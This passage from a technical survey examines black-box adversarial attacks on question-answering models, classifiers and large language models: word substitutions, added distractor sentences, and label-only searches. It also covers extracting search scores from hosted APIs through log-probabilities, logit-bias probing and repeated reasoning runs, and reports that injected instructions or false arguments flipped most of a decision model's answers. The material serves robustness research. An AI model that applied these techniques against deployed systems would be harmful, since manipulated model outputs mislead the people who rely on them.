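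where $S^k$ is the set of those $k$ answers and $s^*$ is the correct one. If the search never gets that far, it returns the string with the lowest expected F1 over the $k$ answers. The table gives F1 on 1,000 questions, including results for a weaker imitation trained on passages of random words.

| Imitation trained on | Search stops when | F1 of imitation | F1 of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | the top answer is wrong | 9.7 | 68.3 |
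| Wikipedia paragraphs | the $k$ best answers are wrong | 10.9 | 42.4 |
| Random words | the top answer is wrong | 3.7 | 76.1 |
| Random words | the $k$ best answers are wrong | 3.6 | 52.2 |

The two rules look equally good on the imitation, but the stricter rule lowers F1 on the target by about 25 points more. The difference doesn't show up in the imitation's F1 because F1 is as flat after an error as before one. Once the top answer has no words in common with the reference, F1 stays at 0 no matter how large the wrong answer's lead is.

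The search on the Tesla question ended with "Gospić" at 0.45 and "Prague" at 0.41. A similar model with slightly different probabilities could easily put "Prague" first again. With $k = 2$, the search would have continued, because "Prague" was still the second most likely answer. It would also have had to push down longer spans such as "Prague where he was to study" if they came second. Nizar and Kobren compare stopping at the first error to over-fitting, since the string may exploit a quirk that only the imitation model has.

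The stricter rule also makes the search run longer. Nizar and Kobren did not run both versions for the same number of steps, so they can't separate the effect of the rule from that of more searching. Still, someone who wants an error that survives a small change in the model should keep searching after the first drop in F1.

The transferred attack was weaker than AddSent with the ordinary stopping rule, but stronger with the stricter rule and the better imitation. AddSent left the same target at 53.2, even without crowdworkers to correct its sentences. The two attacks also found partly different errors. The target had an F1 of 0 on 606 questions under the transferred attack and on 538 under AddSent, but only 404 questions were in both groups. The target already got some of these questions wrong without an attack.

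### Rewording the question

Boreshban and colleagues searched for rewordings of the question and left the passage unchanged. They attacked BERT-large on the first 1,000 questions of SQuAD's validation set, using their version of TextFooler, which requires F1 to fall by more than 90%.

TextFooler succeeded on 230 of the 1,000 questions, with an average of 86 queries, and lowered F1 from 72.3 to 59.1. In the question "What part of Luther's career was one of his most productive?", it replaced "part" with "portion" and "career" with "calling". The table compares it with five other attacks that Boreshban and colleagues adapted in the same way.

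| Attack | Source of edits | Successes | F1 after attack | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | 484 | 40.7 | 15 | 37% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 377 | 50.8 | 61 | 16% |
| TextFooler | Embedding space | 230 | 59.1 | 86 | 15% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 794 | 17.2 | 91 | 32% |
| Sememe PSO | HowNet | 639 | 30.3 | 106 | 19% |
| Genetic | Embedding space | 710 | 23.2 | 1,715 | 22% |

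BERT-Attack and TextFooler made about the same number of queries and both rank the words before replacing them, yet BERT-Attack succeeded more than three times as often. The most likely reason is that it chooses substitutes more freely, since it changed twice the share of words. The genetic algorithm takes its substitutes from an embedding space, as TextFooler does, but it made 20 times as many queries. Looser edits can also ruin the question. For example, Sememe PSO turned "What high maintenance part did Tesla's AC motor not require?" into "what in maintenance percentage did tesla's ac motor not call?"

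The success counts overstate how many correct answers the attacks eliminated. TextFooler lowered EM from 57.1% to 46.2%, a loss of 109 exact matches in 1,000 questions, but it had 230 successes. If failed attacks left the question unchanged, the other 121 successes were on questions that the model had not answered exactly before the attack. Under a relative test, a drop in F1 from 0.4 to 0 is a success, just like a drop from 1 to 0.

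The starting F1 of 72.3 is also surprisingly low, given that Nizar and Kobren measured 89.9 for the smaller BERT-base on a random sample of the same dataset, so the two studies' results are hard to compare. Retraining the model with 10% more examples, all made by BERT-Attack, lowered that attack's success rate only from 79.4% to 74.6%. The retraining also raised TextFooler's success rate from 23.0% to 26.3% and cut F1 on unaltered questions to 64.2.

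Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, ran the search in reverse. They changed the meaning of the question, so that the old answer should no longer be right, and looked for cases where the model kept that answer anyway. This is the weakness that Jia and Liang call overstability. The search score is the change in the probability of the model's original answer $\hat y$,

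$$\Delta = P(\hat y \mid x') - P(\hat y \mid x),$$

and the search tries to raise it. It succeeds once $\Delta$ is above zero, when the model gives the same answer to the altered question with more confidence than before.

In one passage, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it "San Mateo". Asked what Fort Caroline was renamed, BERT-large answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. When the search replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability rose to 0.99.

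Exact match (EM) would be too weak a success test here, because it would count every altered question that got the old answer, even when the model had become much less sure of it. Requiring the answer's probability to rise makes the test stricter, but it may be too strict for confident answers, since a probability of 0.98 has little room to rise. This may partly explain why the questions on which the search succeeded started with a lower average probability than the rest (72.9% compared with 83.8%).

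The target was BERT-large trained on SQuAD 2.0, a later version of the dataset that includes questions with no answer in the passage. A beam search swapped either names for other names of the same type or words for others of the same part of speech. It kept five questions at a time, made up to six swaps and tried up to 256 replacements per question at each step, for a maximum of 7,680 queries.

With name swaps, the search succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that the model had tried to answer. It still succeeded on 44.0% when it tried only 32 replacements per step, so most of the errors were easy to find. Part-of-speech swaps succeeded on up to 95%, but they more often produced incoherent questions or left the right answer unchanged. RoBERTa, a better-trained relative of BERT, was vulnerable to name swaps on 34.5% of questions.

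Training helped more than it had for Boreshban and colleagues. Welbl and colleagues added questions with randomly swapped names to the training data and taught the model to reply "no answer" to them. This cut the search's success rate from 54.7% to 18.9% and left F1 on ordinary questions at 76.5. Training on questions found by the search cut the success rate only to 28.3%.

### Changing the passage's own words

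The remaining attacks edit the text that contains the answer. Cao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *TASA*, first checked which words in that text their target models relied on. When they deleted the ordinary words, except names, that the answer's sentence shared with the question, BERT's F1 fell by 16.7 points. It fell by only 1.8 points when they kept just those shared words and the answer, even though this made the sentence unreadable. The model was largely matching keywords, which may also explain why AddAny's strings contain so many of the question's words.

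TASA makes use of this in two stages:

1. It replaces the shared keywords in the answer sentence with synonyms, so that the sentence matches the question less well. For example, "Tesla investigated" becomes "Tesla looked into".
2. It adds a second version of the sentence to the end of the passage, with the original keywords but different names and a false answer, such as one that begins "Charlie investigated".

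Both stages use the probability of the correct answer's span as the search score. The attack masks each keyword in turn to rank the keywords by importance, then runs a beam search that keeps the five versions that lower this probability most. In the first stage, the search can stop early once all five have lowered the probability by at least a set amount. It never checks whether the answer has changed, so F1 and EM are used only to grade the finished passages.

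On SQuAD, TASA lowered BERT-base's F1 from 88.2 to 50.9. SpanBERT, a larger model trained to predict spans of text, fell from 94.0 to 65.5. The attack was much weaker on datasets with long passages, where one altered sentence and one added sentence make up a small part of the text. BERT's F1 fell by 12 points on NewsQA and 11 on TriviaQA.

QA-Attack ranks every word of the passage instead of looking for the answer sentence. In their 2024 preprint, Li and colleagues rank each word by the sum of its deletion and attention scores, taking the attention weights from a T5 model trained for question answering. They replace the five highest-ranked words, with two substitutes from BERT for each, and count any change in the answer as a success. One of the models they attack is also a T5 model trained for question answering, so the attack on it is not clearly black-box. In the journal version, they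 describe the method as especially suited to "semi-black-box and gray-box attacks".

In the pseudocode, each altered passage has one word replaced, but an example about the Duchy of Normandy changes five words or phrases at once. One of those changes turns "Richard I" into "William I", and the model then names William I of Normandy as the duchy's ruler. This change alters a fact instead of substituting a synonym, so the new answer may be right for the new passage.

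On SQuAD, the reported F1 fell from 88.9 to 4.7 for T5 and from 88.5 to 6.4 for BERT-base. But the figures for older attacks on BERT-base differ greatly from those that Cao and colleagues measured with the same kind of model and the same dataset. The T3 attack in this table adds a machine-generated distracting sentence, and both studies applied TextFooler to the passage.

| Attack on BERT-base | F1 in Cao and colleagues | F1 in Li and colleagues |
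|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| TextFooler | 78.2 | 23.0 |
| T3 | 78.9 | 8.8 |
| TASA | 50.9 | 15.3 |
| QA-Attack | – | 6.4 |

Different settings might explain part of the gap, but the second column also contains inconsistent scores. Li and colleagues report an EM of 13.3 for QA-Attack on BERT-base, about twice its F1. Under the standard definitions, average F1 can't be lower than EM, because every exact match has an F1 of 1. The journal version repeats these figures, and EM exceeds F1 in many of its other results too. It is safer to use the study for its method than for its numbers.

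The comparisons between versions of QA-Attack deserve the same caution. Ranking words by attention and deletion together worked better than using either alone, however many words the attack replaced. In the journal version, Li and colleagues also varied the weight of each part. Giving more weight to deletion weakened the attack considerably, while giving more to attention weakened it only slightly. If that result holds, attention seems to have been a more useful guide to which words to change than the fall in the answer's log-probability when a word was deleted. More substitutes per word also strengthened the attack, lowering T5's F1 on SQuAD from 8.5 with one to 4.7 with two and 2.2 with three.

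### How much of this is due to the search score

AddAny left the same four models with an F1 24.6 points lower than AddSent did, but this gap is weak evidence of how well expected F1 works as a search score, because the attacks also differed in other ways. AddAny could add gibberish and make thousands of queries, while AddSent had to add a grammatical sentence and chose from at most five candidates. Comparisons between versions of a single attack are more informative because fewer things change at a time. The next table gives the target's F1 after each version.

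| Attack | Change | F1 without it | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | Choose the sentence by the model's answer, not at random | 43.4 | 31.3 |
| AddAny | Allow the question's words as well as common words | 46.1 | 6.7 |
| AddAny on the Wikipedia-trained imitation | Require the $k$ best answers to be wrong | 68.3 | 42.4 |
| TASA | Rank the keywords instead of taking them in random order | 52.3 | 50.9 |
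| TASA | Alter the answer sentence | 70.9 | 50.9 |
| TASA | Add the distracting sentence | 67.7 | 50.9 |

The 12-point gain for AddSent is the clearest case of model feedback improving the choice between edits, since both versions draw on the same sentences. The feedback was only the model's answer, without probabilities. This was enough because each sentence was a complete attack that could change the answer by itself. The search therefore did not need to detect progress from an edit that left the answer unchanged, which exact match and F1 cannot measure.

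The largest gain, nearly 40 points for AddAny, came from allowing the search to use the question's words. Both versions used expected F1. The version without those words also had fewer candidates to test, but that probably doesn't explain so large a difference. In TASA, too, the two altered sentences mattered far more than the order of the keywords. The probability score may still have been important despite the small effect of ranking, because the beam search still used it to choose between versions of each sentence.

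The gain on the imitation comes mainly from the success test and the longer search it requires. None of the differences between the six attacks on BERT-large can be attributed to the score, because the attacks use such different edits and query budgets.

AddAny would be a good attack for the missing test, which changes only the search score. It tries up to about 5,000 strings on a question like the Tesla one, so even a search unguided by its score would have thousands of chances to find a string that causes an error. Rerunning AddAny with the F1 of the top answer as its score, while keeping the candidate words and number of queries the same, would show how many of its successes depend on expected F1 and how many come from the number of attempts.

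## Getting a usable score from a large language model

Researchers who attack a small reading-comprehension model usually run it themselves, so they can read every probability it computes. Many larger models run only on a company's servers, and the company decides which probabilities to return. The score available for the search therefore depends on the service as well as on the form of the question.

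### Multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score because the answer is a single letter. Suppose the Tesla question has four options: A for Gospić, B for Prague, C for Budapest and D for Vienna. The searcher reads the logits of the four letters at the point where the model would write its answer and applies the softmax to only those four.

If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.30, the other letters 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and all other tokens 0.50, the option probabilities are 0.60 for Prague and 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 for the rest. An edit might make the model more likely to begin its reply with "The" and halve the probability of every letter. The option probabilities would stay the same, so the change of format would not count as progress in the search.

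*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues, 2025) used this score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. It attacked three models on 285 questions with two methods from the TextAttack library, BAE (word replacements) and DeepWordBug (misspellings). Both methods could change the question and the instructions but not the options. The paper calls its access white-box because the researchers ran the models themselves. But the searches it reports in detail needed only the option probabilities, so this report treats them as black-box.

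The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show the average number of points the other two models lost on the same edited questions.

| Model attacked | Before | After BAE | After DeepWordBug | Others' loss, BAE | Others' loss, DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 59 | 47 | 47 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 74 | 52 | 59 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69 | 53 | 61 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

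The study tested whether an attack could harm one model but not its competitors, which would distort a ranking. An attack counted as selective if the target's accuracy fell over 10 points more than the other models' did. BAE met this standard on Qwen2-7B, which lost 22 points while the others lost 8 and 9.

To make the attacks more selective, Dubrovsky and colleagues added a filter that accepts an edited question only if the target model gets it wrong and the other models get it right. With the filter, BAE lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 13 points, while Qwen2-7B's accuracy did not change and Llama-3.1-8B's rose by 2 points. But if the filter is applied to every edit, the search can no longer build on an edit that only lowers the correct option's probability. This may be why BAE's effect on another model, Llama-3.2-11B, shrank from 17 points to 10, but its effect on Qwen2-7B grew from 22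 points to 27.

These figures should be read with some caution. In the three-model comparison, seven of the eighteen results with the filter cover only college chemistry, yet the study subtracts them from accuracy on the full set. For unfiltered BAE on Qwen2-7B, it reports a loss of 22 points in one table and 5 in another. Some of the errors may also be failures of format, because the models could write only one token and any reply without a valid letter counted as wrong. One of the edits replaced "Answer:" with "note", which might well stop a model from replying with a letter.

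### Free-text answers

To score a free-text answer, the searcher needs the probability of each token in the reference. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, gives all the logits at every position in a single pass, even when the reference is unlikely.

A hosted service may offer much less. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns the log-probability of each token in the reply and can list up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The option covers only text that the model writes, so the searcher cannot submit "Prague" and get its loss.

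Despite this restriction, the searcher can still compute the loss while the model answers "Prague". The reply includes the log-probabilities of "Pra" and "gue", and the negative of their sum is the loss without the end token. Once the model writes "Gospić" instead, the answer has changed and the search can stop. If the searcher wants to continue, "Pra" will often be among the 20 alternatives for the first token, but the reply won't include the probability of "gue" after "Pra". If "Pra" is missing from a full list, its probability is at most that of the twentieth token. If that token has a probability of 0.001, for example, the loss on "Prague" is at least 6.9.

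The searcher can tell the model to reply with only the city's name, and keep that instruction fixed throughout the search, so that changes in the answer's wording don't affect the score.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). It is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it has no setting to turn the reasoning off. According to OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-6 Astra*, the three related models GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have this setting.

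Turning off reasoning may not be enough to get a full list of alternative tokens. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that three older models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, returned log-probabilities for the tokens they wrote. But requests to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives produced server errors. One user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but still got an error from its smaller version. A searcher therefore has to test the exact model and settings before relying on a score that uses the probability of a competing token.

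### Answers that follow sampled reasoning

A reasoning model usually samples its intermediate steps at random, so the same question can lead to different reasoning and a different answer. The probability of the correct answer is an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

$$p(a^* \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a^* \mid x, r).$$

Here $r$ is one complete piece of reasoning, and a single run gives the searcher at most $p(a^* \mid x, r)$. Suppose that in 60% of runs the reasoning includes the fact that Tesla's uncles paid for him to go to Prague, and the model then gives "Prague" a probability of 0.95. In the other 40% the reasoning gets the passage wrong, and the model gives "Prague" 0.05. The average is 0.59, but no single run returns a number close to it. The log-probability of the final answer is then hardly more informative than the answer itself, because the reasoning has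 usually determined the answer before the model writes it.

A searcher who receives log-probabilities can reduce this noise by averaging $p(a^* \mid x, r)$ over many runs instead of counting how often the answer is "Prague". In this example, the variance of a single run is 0.194 for the probability and 0.242 for the count, so averaging probabilities takes about 20% fewer runs. Comparing "relocate" (0.64) with "shift" (0.58) then takes about 420 runs per word instead of about 530. This advantage disappears if the model is nearly certain of its answer at the end of every run.

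Each of those runs generates a full piece of reasoning. A searcher who counts answers needs 5,300 runs for the ten versions of the Tesla question, which produce 2.65 million tokens at 500 tokens per run. At OpenAI's standard prices, announced in September 2026, that output would cost about $1.33 with GPT-6 Luna and $26.50 with GPT-6 Sol. An attack on 1,000 such questions would cost a thousand times as much. The chat interface can return up to 128 replies to one request, but OpenAI charges for the tokens in all of them, so counting requests can badly understate the cost of a search.

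Too few runs can also make a failing search look successful. If 50 substitutes all leave the true probability of "Prague" at 0.60, and the searcher samples ten answers for each, the lowest average will usually be 0.2 or 0.3 by chance. A greedy search would keep that substitute and record a large gain that does not exist. Retesting the chosen edit with fresh samples exposes the mistake, and it takes far fewer runs than sampling all 50 more heavily.

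Another way to avoid the noise is to generate the reasoning once, for the original question, and place the same text after every edited version. With an open-weight model, the searcher can then compute the answer's probability exactly. But if the reasoning concludes that Tesla went to Prague, the model will probably repeat that conclusion however the question is edited. This score would miss every edit that works by changing the reasoning. Turning the reasoning off has a similar drawback, since an error found that way may disappear when reasoning is turned back on.

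### Models that choose from fixed answers

Typed decision models return probabilities without writing any text. Such a model takes some content and a question about it, and returns the probability of "yes", a choice from a list of options, or a level on a scale. The best known is Jev, made by TypeSafe. Hu and colleagues built JevAdvBench to test how easily edits can change Jev's decisions.

Their search ranks edits first by whether they make the answer wrong, then by loss, with the highest first. For a choice between options, the loss is the negative of the margin. For a yes-or-no question, it is the distance between the probability of "yes" and the correct answer, 1 or 0. For a scale, it is the distance between the correct level and the probability-weighted average level. If Jev gives levels 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.20, the average is 1.95. If the correct level is 2,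 the loss is 0.05. The answer becomes wrong once the average is more than half a level away from 2, so the loss can rise well before the answer becomes wrong.

JevAdvBench has 862 questions and twelve kinds of edit, each with its own query budget. The synonym search replaces the most important words greedily, much as TextFooler does, but takes its substitutes from a language model. To allow for Jev's variation between runs, Hu and colleagues sent each finished edit three more times and counted it as a success only if at least two answers were wrong. When they sent unaltered questions again, 4 of 2,388 answers (0.17%) were wrong. The table shows five of the twelve kinds of edit.

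| Edit | Query budget | Median queries per success | Correct decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character changes | 1,024 | 578 | 24.1% |
| Synonyms | 256 | 109 | 9.1% |
| Paraphrase of one sentence | 64 | 18 | 8.0% |
| New order of options | 128 | 24 | 2.4% |
| Added invalid argument | 96 | 24 | 77.2% |

Across all twelve, the attacks changed 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions. Most of these changes came from added text containing an argument for a wrong answer or an instruction to choose it. The kind of word-substitution search that made BERT misclassify most film reviews rarely worked here. The tasks and constraints differ too much for a direct comparison, but the low success rate with a fine-grained loss suggests that such a loss can't make up for a lack of synonyms that push the model toward a wrong answer.

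The 9.1% excludes edits that might have changed the correct answer. With those included, synonym substitution appeared to succeed 27.5% of the time. Without further searching, the remaining edits also changed between 3.2% and 10.4% of the correct decisions made by eight models other than Jev.

For the three kinds of rewording, a single proposal from a language model changed only 0.8% of decisions in a sample. The full search, which made many more attempts, changed 13.4% of decisions across all eligible questions.

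### How rounding brings back the plateau

Even when a service returns a probability for every option, rounding can leave the search without a direction. If a model is nearly certain of "Prague" and the service rounds its probabilities to two decimals, small changes in the probability may not show. The log-odds in the table, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), would have to fall to zero for the probability to reach one half.

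| Question | True probability of "Prague" | Log-odds | Reported probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9999 | 9.2 | 1.00 |
| "move" → "go" | 0.9993 | 7.3 | 1.00 |
| "move" → "relocate" | 0.9985 | 6.5 | 1.00 |
| "move" → "shift" | 0.9962 | 5.6 | 1.00 |

"Shift" has moved the log-odds about two-fifths of the way to zero, but the searcher computes a loss of −ln 1.00 = 0 for all four questions. If there are only two options, the margin doesn't help either, because the rival's reported probability is always 0.00. The reported probability changes only when the true probability drops below 0.995, where the log-odds are 5.3. Rounding to four decimals would distinguish all four questions, because it hides changes only above 0.99995, where the log-odds are 9.9.

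Rounding matters much less when the model is unsure. Near a probability of 0.5, a step of 0.01 changes the log-odds by only 0.04, so two decimals can rank most edits. The plateau occurs at the start of the search, when the model is most confident and the search has to choose its first edits.

According to *JevBreak*, Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API, a service launched in October 2026 that returns typed answers, report probabilities to two decimal places. An example from Hu and colleagues may show the plateau this rounding creates. A customer asks how many virtual bank cards they can make per day, and Jev has to choose what a complete answer must contain. Jev chose correctly with a reported confidence of 1.00, which stayed the same after the character, word and sentence edits that the searches returned. The character search had a budget of 1,024 queries and returned a text that differed from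 the original by one space.

A search can sometimes cross such a plateau by changing two words before comparing scores. The Tesla question has only six pairs of substitutes to try, but two words with 50 substitutes each would give 2,500 pairs.

### Searching with labels alone

If a service returns only its answer, a search that starts from the original text has no score until the answer changes. Most label-only attacks therefore first find a heavily altered text that the model already gets wrong, then make it more like the original while the model's answer stays wrong. The search score is the similarity between the altered and original texts, which changes with almost every edit. A separate program can compute it without querying the model.

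Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *HQA-Attack*, give a clear version of this method for text classifiers:

1. Replace the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms, and repeat until the model gives a wrong label.
2. Among the original words whose return would leave the label wrong, restore the one that brings the text closest to the original. Repeat until restoring any remaining word would make the label right again.
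3. For each word that is still changed, sample other synonyms and move towards those that bring the text closer in meaning, as long as the label stays wrong.

Suppose the model answers the Tesla question wrongly only when "shift" replaces "move" and "metropolis" replaces "city". Choosing substitutes for both words at random finds this pair one time in six, so the first step takes six queries on average. The search then restores "move", and the model gives the correct answer, "Prague". Restoring "city" instead has the same result, so the search keeps both changes. Restoring words takes more queries on longer texts, and with ten changed words it can take up to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55.

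The random starting text is usually poor, and most of the improvement comes later. Against a convolutional network on short film reviews, the share of changed words fell from 39% in the starting texts to 11% in the finished ones. On the longer IMDB reviews, it fell from 31% to 3%. Each search was limited to 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues also attacked commercial services from Google and Alibaba, with 350 queries per review. The finished texts differed from the originals in about 7% of their words for Google and about 6% for Alibaba.

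Human readers did not always think the meaning had stayed the same. Volunteers correctly labelled 94.2% of the original short reviews but only 87.4% of those altered to fool BERT. A search that starts from a text with many changes can keep a change that makes a different answer correct, because that change also keeps the model's label different from the original.

Different label-only attacks succeed on different texts. Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, therefore run HQA-Attack, VIWHard and TextHacker in sequence. If one fails, the next starts from the original text with what remains of a 1,000-query budget. VIWHard uses a separate model to identify important words without querying the target, while TextHacker learns which words matter from its earlier edits. Chen and colleagues chose the sequence using 100 film reviews and a BERT model, and used it unchanged on other models and datasets.

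The table gives percentage success rates against the large language model Qwen2.5, both with instructions alone (zero-shot) and after training on the task (fine-tuned). LimeAttack, another label-only method, estimates word importance with a local explanation technique.

| Dataset | Zero-shot: OASIS | HQA-Attack | LimeAttack | Fine-tuned: OASIS | HQA-Attack | LimeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
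| SST-2 (sentiment) | 48.7 | 18.5 | 47.2 | 42.0 | 37.5 | 22.9 |
| AG News (topics) | 60.4 | 19.3 | 53.6 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 15.7 |
| Yahoo (topics) | 51.5 | 18.7 | 49.4 | 56.5 | 55.8 | 22.1 |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 40.1 | 16.1 | 38.3 | 64.2 | 61.3 | 16.2 |

The sequence has the highest rate in every row, but often by a small margin. Its main advantage is that it works in both settings, whereas HQA-Attack is weak on the zero-shot model and LimeAttack on the fine-tuned one. So a failure by any single label-only method is weak evidence that no error exists. Successes also need checking. OASIS allowed changes to at most 10% of the words and required a similarity of at least 0.9, but accepted a text containing the words "coldly are now two signs".

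These are all classification tasks. In question answering, a label-only search depends heavily on its success test. If the test is exact match and the reference answer is "Prague", a reply of "the city of Prague" counts as an error. The search could then restore nearly every original word without changing that reply, and return an almost unaltered question that the model answered correctly. Requiring an F1 of 0 rules out this case, but an alias such as "Praha" would still count as an error.

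Label-only searches also tend to end close to the point where the answer changes, because they restore words until restoring one more would undo the error. If the model's replies vary, the final text may produce the wrong answer in only half of the runs. A search with access to probabilities can require a margin, as Hu and colleagues did. A label-only search can instead repeat each query and accept a text only if the answer is wrong every time. An edit that works half the time would pass three such runs 1 time in 8.

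Some services that return no probabilities may still let a searcher measure the margin. OpenAI documents a setting that adds a chosen amount, between −100 and 100, to a token's logit before the model picks its next token. If the model always takes the most likely token, the smallest addition to "Gos" that makes it write "Gospić" instead of "Prague" equals the gap between the two first tokens' logits. A searcher who halves the range with each query can find a gap between 0 and 25.6 to within 0.1 in eight queries. Scoring each edit then takes eight queries instead of one, but the search has a graded score again. The model must accept this setting and give repeatable answers, and the searcher has to choose the rival city in advance.

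## What a found error or a failed search shows

When an edit changes a model's answer, either the model has made a mistake or the edit has changed the correct answer. The loss rises in both cases. A failed search may mean that the model is robust or that the search was poor.

### Why the loss favours edits that change the correct answer

BoolQ is a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. One passage says that the Avalanche, a pickup truck, was "not available as a GMC, but only as a Chevrolet", so the answer to the question of whether there is a GMC version is no. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, print a version of this passage altered with TextFooler's substitutes, in which "affordable" replaces "available". A truck that was not affordable as a GMC presumably existed as one, so "no" is no longer clearly right.

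Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 0.95 on the original passage, for a loss of 0.05. Replacing "available" with "obtainable" preserves the meaning and lowers the probability to 0.90, for a loss of 0.11. Replacing it with "affordable" changes the meaning, and the model correctly lowers the probability to 0.30, for a loss of 1.20. A search for the highest loss keeps "affordable" and records this correct response as an error. As models improve, their predictions change less with true synonyms and more with changes of meaning, so this problem should grow.

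The more substitutes a search tests, the more likely it is to test an invalid one, meaning one that changes the correct answer. If 2% of the substitutes that pass the filters are invalid, a search that tests 100 of them has an 87% chance of testing at least one invalid substitute. The search will keep an invalid substitute if it raises the loss most.

Ivgi and Berant measured this effect by asking 25 graduate students to label original texts, texts with random edits, and texts with edits that a search had selected from the same allowed set. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent.

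| Dataset | Original | Random edits | Edits selected by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| SST-2 film reviews | 97.0 | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 91.5 | 83.5 |

Random edits did little or no harm, but the edits the search picked misled people more often. The gap was widest on BoolQ, where a single word in the passage can decide the answer. The samples were small (50 IMDB reviews and 100 texts from each of the other datasets, with two readers per text), and the filters were stricter than TextFooler's.

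### What the filters miss

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements made by PWWS, an attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense it had in the text. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense. For example, "urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in some contexts, but not in "I highly recommend it". A program assigned the senses, so some are probably wrong.

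The other sources of substitutes contained even fewer synonyms. Among the 30 nearest words in the embedding space that TextFooler uses, only about one was a WordNet synonym for any sense of the original word. BERT's 30 most likely words contained fewer than one on average. Some of the rest may still be harmless in a particular text, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to check them.

They then tested whether similarity scores could filter out the bad substitutes. Word similarity scored 0.98 at separating synonyms from antonyms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.63 at separating synonyms of the right sense from those of a wrong one. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses to filter whole sentences, gave sentences with antonyms about the same similarity as sentences with synonyms, probably because the altered sentence shares most of its words with the original.

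A filter designed for one task can also fail on another. Jin and colleagues give an entailment example whose first sentence describes a kid running in a red hat. "A kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would rarely matter in a film review. For BoolQ, Ivgi and Berant barred changes to passage words that also appear in the question as nouns, adjectives or adverbs. That rule protects "GMC" and "Avalanche", but not "available", which isn't in the question.

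### What human readers found

Jin and colleagues had people check 100 film reviews and 100 SNLI pairs altered by TextFooler, with two native English speakers on each task. People gave the original and altered texts the same label for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the pairs. On a scale where 1 means similar, 0.5 ambiguous and 0 dissimilar, the judges rated similarity in meaning at 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for the pairs.

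Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, objected that readers may call two sentences similar just because they differ by a few words. They instead asked readers how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, below the paper's minimum of 4.

They then used human ratings to choose stricter filters. A substitute now needed a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original word, and the altered sentence needed a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original sentence. A grammar checker also had to find no new errors. The search stayed the same. The table shows the results of attacks on BERT.

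| Dataset | Meaning score, original filters | Meaning score, strict filters | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The strict filters also remove good substitutes, since Berger and colleagues found that the average word has fewer than one neighbour at a similarity of 0.9. Invalid edits therefore may not account for all of the 70 or 80 points lost from the original success rates. When Morris and colleagues dropped only the word-similarity filter, success rose again to between 53% and 87%. The true rate of valid errors probably lies between the two sets of results.

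A larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), found big differences between attacks. In it, 378 people labelled reviews as positive or negative, where each review was either original or altered by one of nine attacks on DistilBERT. They chose the correct label for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered reviews. The figure was 85.9% for TextFooler, which was not significantly below the originals, 71.1% for BERT-Attack, and 55.4% for BAE, which was hardly better than guessing. BERT-Attack's much higher success rate than TextFooler's on SQuAD may therefore be due partly to edits that changed the question's meaning.

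The two studies can both be right about TextFooler. A review usually contains several signs of the writer's opinion, so it can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly positive. A question about one fact can lose less before its answer changes. *SSCAE* (2024) reports that human accuracy fell by 6.5 points on Yelp reviews altered by its own attack, and by more on MultiNLI. The paper attributes this to the many words shared by the two sentences in a MultiNLI pair, since changing those words makes the pair harder for people to judge. A question and its passage share words in the same way.

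Studies of large language models check altered texts in different ways. In *TF-Attack* (2024), ten crowdworkers judged 100 successful examples from each of two datasets. They labelled 93% of the original IMDB reviews correctly and 87% of the altered ones. However, the researchers removed widely differing ratings before averaging, which may have hidden the most doubtful texts. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which attacks models that review scientific papers, readers identified papers altered by BERT-Attack only 50% of the time, no better than chance. But an edit can change the meaning even if readers are unlikely to notice it, such as the deletion of one "not" from a long paper.

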